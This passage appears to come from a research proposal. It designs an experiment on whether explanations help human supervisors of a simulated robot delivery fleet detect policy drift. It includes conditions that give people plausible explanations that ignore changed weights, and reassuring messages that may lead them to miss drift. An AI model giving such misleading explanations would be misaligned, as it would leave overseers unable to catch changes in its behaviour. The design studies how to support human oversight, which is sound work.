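An experiment on that question could use a simulated version of the invented delivery fleet. Every participant would receive the approved baseline and a month of performance figures. In each case, on-time deliveries would fall from 95% to 86%, for one of four reasons:

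| | Approved weight and constraint unchanged | Weight or constraint changed |
|---|---|---|
| Streets unchanged | The app now records deliveries later | Drift |
| Roadworks begin | Legitimate adaptation | Drift combined with roadworks |

Participants could not use the figures to tell these cases apart, so reacting to a large fall would not be enough to succeed. Further cases should hold deliveries at 95% while the robots pass closer to people. The researchers would train each policy with known weights and check that the drifted policies make different choices on some trips. Otherwise, participants would be trying to detect a difference that had no effect on the robots' choices.

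Random assignment to five groups would separate the information in an explanation from its tone and format:

| Group | What participants see besides the baseline and figures |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Reassurance | A message in every case that the fleet is adapting to current conditions |
| Alternatives | Routes that the robots rejected, with energy use and arrival times but no reasons |
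| Faithful explanation | The same routes, with the trade-off the policy made and the energy figure at which it would switch |
| Unreliable explanation | The same format, but with a plausible reason that ignores any change in the weights |

The alternatives group is the comparison that Sukkerd and colleagues' study lacked.

Participants could first buy a route test of their own design. They would then decide whether to leave the fleet alone or restore the approved policy, and estimate the probability of drift. The researchers would record whether the test could distinguish the possible causes, since Dissanayake and colleagues found that many people check things that cannot reveal the fault. A second task would compete for participants' attention, as in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), where participants supervised a robot while also checking the objects it had detected.

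To judge how much intervention is too much, an experiment needs a penalty for each kind of mistake. Suppose a participant loses 1 point for a needless intervention and 9 for missed drift, the same ratio as $4,000 to $36,000, and that drift is present in one case in ten. Participants then do best by intervening whenever the evidence is more likely under drift than under legitimate adaptation. For people with a sensitivity of 1.1, this rule produces false alarms in about 29% of legitimate cases. A group with the same sensitivity that intervened in 40% of legitimate cases would be intervening too often.

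The claim would hold if the group without explanations intervened more often than its best rate, and faithful explanations reduced needless interventions without increasing missed drift. If the reassuring message reduced needless interventions just as much but led people to miss more drift, it would only have made them more reluctant to intervene. If the unreliable explanations worked as well as the faithful ones, people would be responding to the format rather than the information.

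Each person might judge 100 cases, ten of them with drift, in five sessions over several weeks. Repeated sessions matter because the effect of Rosenthal and Carter's explanation disappeared by the third map. If true sensitivity varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, researchers would need about 30 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in sensitivity of 0.5 between two groups at the 5% significance level. They would need about 80 per group, or 400 people in all, to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.3.
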